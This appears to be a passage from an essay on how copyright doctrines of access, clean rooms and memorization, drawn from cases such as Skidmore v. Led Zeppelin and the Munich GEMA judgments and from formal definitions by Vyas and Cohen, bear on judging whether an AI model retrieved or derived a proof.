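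Access becomes a problem as evidence when a court uses it to decide whether copying was unlawful. A three-note phrase that anybody may use doesn't become one composer's property just because the defendant owned the record. *Nimmer on Copyright*, a standard American treatise, points out that a defendant can know the plaintiff's work thoroughly and still produce something that doesn't infringe.

The Ninth Circuit gave up the inverse ratio rule in a dispute over the opening of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". The plaintiff, Michael Skidmore, represented the estate of Randy Wolfe, who wrote the instrumental "Taurus" for the band Spirit. A jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two works were not substantially similar. Skidmore appealed, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury about the rule. Loeb & Loeb's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) reports that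 he also objected to an instruction that copyright does not protect common elements such as descending chromatic scales, which he said the band had copied.

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), an enlarged panel of Ninth Circuit judges rejected the appeal and overruled the court's earlier decisions supporting the rule. It said the rule "defies logic", has no basis in the copyright statute and creates uncertainty. Courts had applied it inconsistently and in ways that blurred the difference between copying and unlawful copying. It was also unclear how much less similarity a plaintiff had to show for a given amount of access.

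The court also thought that technology had made access much less meaningful. When almost anyone can play a song or film on demand, a plaintiff can establish access by showing that the work is online. WilmerHale's *En Banc Court Overturns Rule That a High Degree of Access* (2020) adds that the court thought the rule was unfair because it made popular works easier to protect than obscure ones. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the rule, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In the Ninth Circuit, access can still be evidence of copying, but it no longer reduces how much similarity a plaintiff must show to prove that the copying was unlawful.

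### When access is nearly universal

The court's point about streaming applies even more strongly to a large language model, because developers train it on much of what is publicly available. If the model has had access to nearly every published proof, access doesn't show which ones it copied. The starting odds that the model retrieved a proof have to be based on something more specific, such as whether it can recite that proof.

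Universal access also makes accidental resemblances easier to find. Suppose a new tune has a one-in-a-million chance of closely resembling any particular existing song. If a composer knows 100 songs, about one in every 10,000 tunes they write will resemble one of those songs by accident. If a model is trained on 10 million songs, each tune it writes will accidentally resemble about 10 of them on average. Anyone who searches the whole training collection for a match should therefore require a closer resemblance for the model than for the composer, which is the opposite of the inverse ratio rule.

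This problem doesn't arise if someone names the published solution before the test, as Schwartz did in First Proof.

### Clean rooms and the demands of function

A defendant can avoid access to the original by using a clean room. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) points out that even close similarities must then come from independent creation, as long as nobody on the team already knew the original.

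The law doesn't require a clean room, which is a way of producing evidence that a program was written independently. A defendant without one can still win by other means, as the maintainer of chardet argued about his rewrite. A model trained on the original program can't provide clean-room evidence.

A clean room can also supply a matched baseline after the fact. In NEC v. Intel, which a California court decided in 1989, the companies disputed whether NEC had copied Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's code, so NEC could not deny access. For the lawsuit, NEC had another engineer, working in a clean room, write microcode for the same task. That version resembled Intel's in much the same ways as the disputed one, and the judge found this compelling evidence that the resemblances came from the constraints of the task.

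Courts can also remove such resemblances before making any comparison. In Computer Associates v. Altai, decided in 1992, a programmer had moved from the first company to the second and taken source code with him, which made up about 30% of a new Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite those parts without looking at the old code. To judge the rewrite, the Second Circuit used three steps:

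- *Abstraction* describes the program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines of code.
- *Filtration* removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, material in the public domain, and anything dictated by efficiency or by the hardware, other software and ordinary practices of the industry.
- *Comparison* looks for similarities in what is left.

Little remained in common after filtration, and the court cleared the rewritten program. The original version, with the copied code, did infringe.

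An evaluator also has good reason to discount similarities that function dictates, but it would be a mistake to discount everything that copyright leaves unprotected. A published proof may depend on an auxiliary function that nobody else had thought of. Copyright law would exclude this choice as an idea, but a model's use of the same function may be the best evidence of retrieval. The labels that AI systems reused in First Proof are probably too slight for copyright to protect on their own, but they were still strong evidence of where the argument came from.

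### The Munich judgments on memorized songs

In November 2025, a Munich court decided a case that required it to consider whether AI models had memorized song lyrics they were trained on. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and then asked for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbot did not search online when it answered.

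OpenAI replied that the outputs were hallucinations and that hardly any were word-for-word copies. It also argued that GEMA had steered the model, because some of the tests used customized versions of the chatbot with instructions presenting it as an expert that knew all song lyrics. It denied that the model contained any identifiable record of the songs, saying that training had adjusted the weights and that the probability of a particular sequence of words arose only when someone entered a prompt.

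The court ruled that it could establish memorization by comparing the original lyrics with the output from a simple prompt. According to PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It found that the lyrics were present in the model's weights in a form that a prompt could make readable. Under German law that was a reproduction, even though nobody could point to a separate file inside the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because such simple prompts had not provoked them. It rejected a claim that the altered lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights.

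When a model's output matches a song's lyrics, the match is convincing evidence of memory, because nobody can work out the second verse of a song from its title. A mathematical answer can be just as long and still follow from the question, as the 31 digits of 2 to the power 100 do. The length and complexity of a matching answer therefore rule out chance but not derivation. To infer that the model recalled a solution, an evaluator needs matching details that are both long and arbitrary.

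The judgment's account of the facts states that researchers who don't know the training data can tell whether an output contains memorized material by combining measures such as perplexity and entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token). This claim is stronger than the research supports, because Cooper and colleagues showed that low perplexity isn't enough to show memorization without a matched baseline.

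OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then the lower court had extended its reasoning to music, ruling largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that Suno did not dispute having trained on them. As in the OpenAI case, relatively simple prompts had produced recognizable versions. Suno blamed the prompts, but the court rejected that argument, according to the law firm CMS.

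The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which stores an imperfect version of the original. An English court had taken the opposite view of stored copies in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI. Some copyright experts also reject the comparison, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They argue that a model holds only scattered information and assembles an output from probabilities when prompted.

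For an evaluator, much of this dispute is about the meaning of "copy". Whether scattered numbers count as one matters for liability, but either side can accept that the model could produce the song because it was trained on it. Neither judgment dealt with a case like chardet, where the new text has almost nothing in common with the old.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues turned the legal idea of access into a mathematical condition on models. They compare the model that people actually use with a "safe" model that trained without a particular copyrighted work. If the real model is hardly more likely than the safe one to produce something like that work, then training on the work has made little difference. They call such a model *near access-free*, and the condition implies

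p(V | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(V | x)

Here x is the prompt, and V is the event that the output is substantially similar to the copyrighted work. The left side is the probability of V for the real model, and safe(V | x) is the probability of V for the safe model, which never saw the work. The number k limits, in bits, how much the two models can differ. The real model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce output substantially similar to the work.

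Suppose the safe model would produce a resemblance once in a billion attempts. With k = 10, the real model does so at most 1,024 times in a billion, or about once in a million. With k = 30, the limit is above 100%, so the condition guarantees nothing.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the first model recites song A half the time, the second recites song B half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Each song has a probability of zero in one of the models, so the combined model recites neither. Every other output becomes twice as likely as it was in either model, so k is 1.

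Cohen proves that models can meet the condition and still copy word for word. One proof uses an artificial training method, which produces a model that stores each work with a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. Such a model might return the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* when asked for rhyming advice about proceeding in life. For that prompt, the model trained on the half with the poem gives the poem a probability of 100% and every other text zero. The other model gives the poem a tiny probability, as it does any text. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each text leaves only the poem above zero, and rescaling raises it to 100%. This doesn't violate the original guarantee, because k can differ from prompt to prompt and is very large for this one.

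The other proof keeps k small for each prompt but lets the user send many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers 0 or 1 at random. A model with k = 0.1 can answer 1 about 53.6% of the time when a given bit of the training data is 1, and 46.4% of the time when it is 0. After a thousand answers, the more common one matches the bit about 99% of the time. By repeating this for each bit, the user can reconstruct the entire training set, even though each answer is nearly random. Both constructions are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice.

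There is also a legal objection to comparing a model with a safe model. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue, in a passage Cohen quotes, that someone who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied from somewhere else. Copyright law is concerned with how the defendant actually made the work. The comparison addresses what would have happened without access, which is a different question whenever the model had more than one way to reach the same output.

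### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative is to protect *blameless* users, who would be very unlikely to copy if they worked with a model trained in a clean room. No sensible guarantee can cover every user, because a user can make almost any model infringe by pasting in a protected text and asking for it back.

To create this imaginary clean room, we remove one copyrighted work from the training data, along with everything derived from it in a way that matters for copyright. We then retrain the model and let the user work with it as before. A user is blameless to degree β if, whichever work we remove, they have at most a probability β of producing something substantially similar to it or to any other copyrighted work that the data gives no access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every such user has at most a probability κ of copying any copyrighted work with the real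 model. This definition closes both loopholes in near access-freeness because it covers the user's whole session and allows them to know a work's ideas.

Cohen proves that some training methods satisfy the definition. They must be *differentially private*, which means that adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by no more than a fixed factor, e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The data must also be "golden", with no more than one document that derives from any given copyrighted work. If the data gives access to N copyrighted works, the guarantee holds for

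κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen's example has ε = 5, so e^ε is about 148, and N = 200,000. Suppose someone writing a wedding toast accepts a 10% risk of copying. If we ignore δ, the formula requires β to be about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor of 148. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can reach a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the toast writer might just meet the requirement, but a novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk of copying would fall far short.

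The conditions are hard to meet. Cohen calls it hopeless to assemble a golden dataset large enough to train a general language model, though a dataset of tens of thousands of documents might be feasible for fine-tuning. Nobody, including the user, can check that the user is blameless. Cohen also admits to having no good answer for why people should be able to avoid the influence of works they know well, beyond "I can't shake the belief that I could do it."

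Both definitions are least informative in the cases that most interest evaluators. They give useful guarantees when a model without access would almost never produce the work, as with a novel or a song, but many competent solvers may answer a well-posed problem with the same short proof. If a safe model would write that proof 40% of the time, near access-freeness with k = 2 caps the real model's probability of writing it at 160%, which rules nothing out. Under Cohen's definition, a user who asks for the proof has a high chance of matching it even in the clean room, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Both definitions describe a model's behaviour over many possible outputs, so neither can classify a particular answer as retrieved or derived.

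### Where the legal answer and the evaluator's answer differ

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for others to use, so that it rewards authors without giving anyone a monopoly on a method. If a model recalls the one difficult construction in a published proof and writes it up in its own words and notation, a court could find no infringement, but an evaluator testing whether the model can invent such constructions should give it no credit for that step. Conversely, a model that recites a textbook proof word for word may infringe the textbook's copyright even if it could have found the proof on its own.

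Courts also assign burdens for reasons that have little to do with how often people copy. An American plaintiff has to show that copying is more likely than not, or lose even if the defendant did copy. Harrison had to pay for copying that he didn't know about, because infringement doesn't depend on intent. Similarly, under Cohen's proposal for dividing the cost of infringement, the company that provides the model would pay whenever the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could settle that by examining the data, and the company would have a reason to remove duplicates. But the company would pay even if the user had copied the work from a book on their own shelf.

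A court has to decide for one side, so it needs rules for cases where the evidence is inconclusive, whereas an evaluator can report that the evidence favours retrieval by 3 to 1 without deciding the question.
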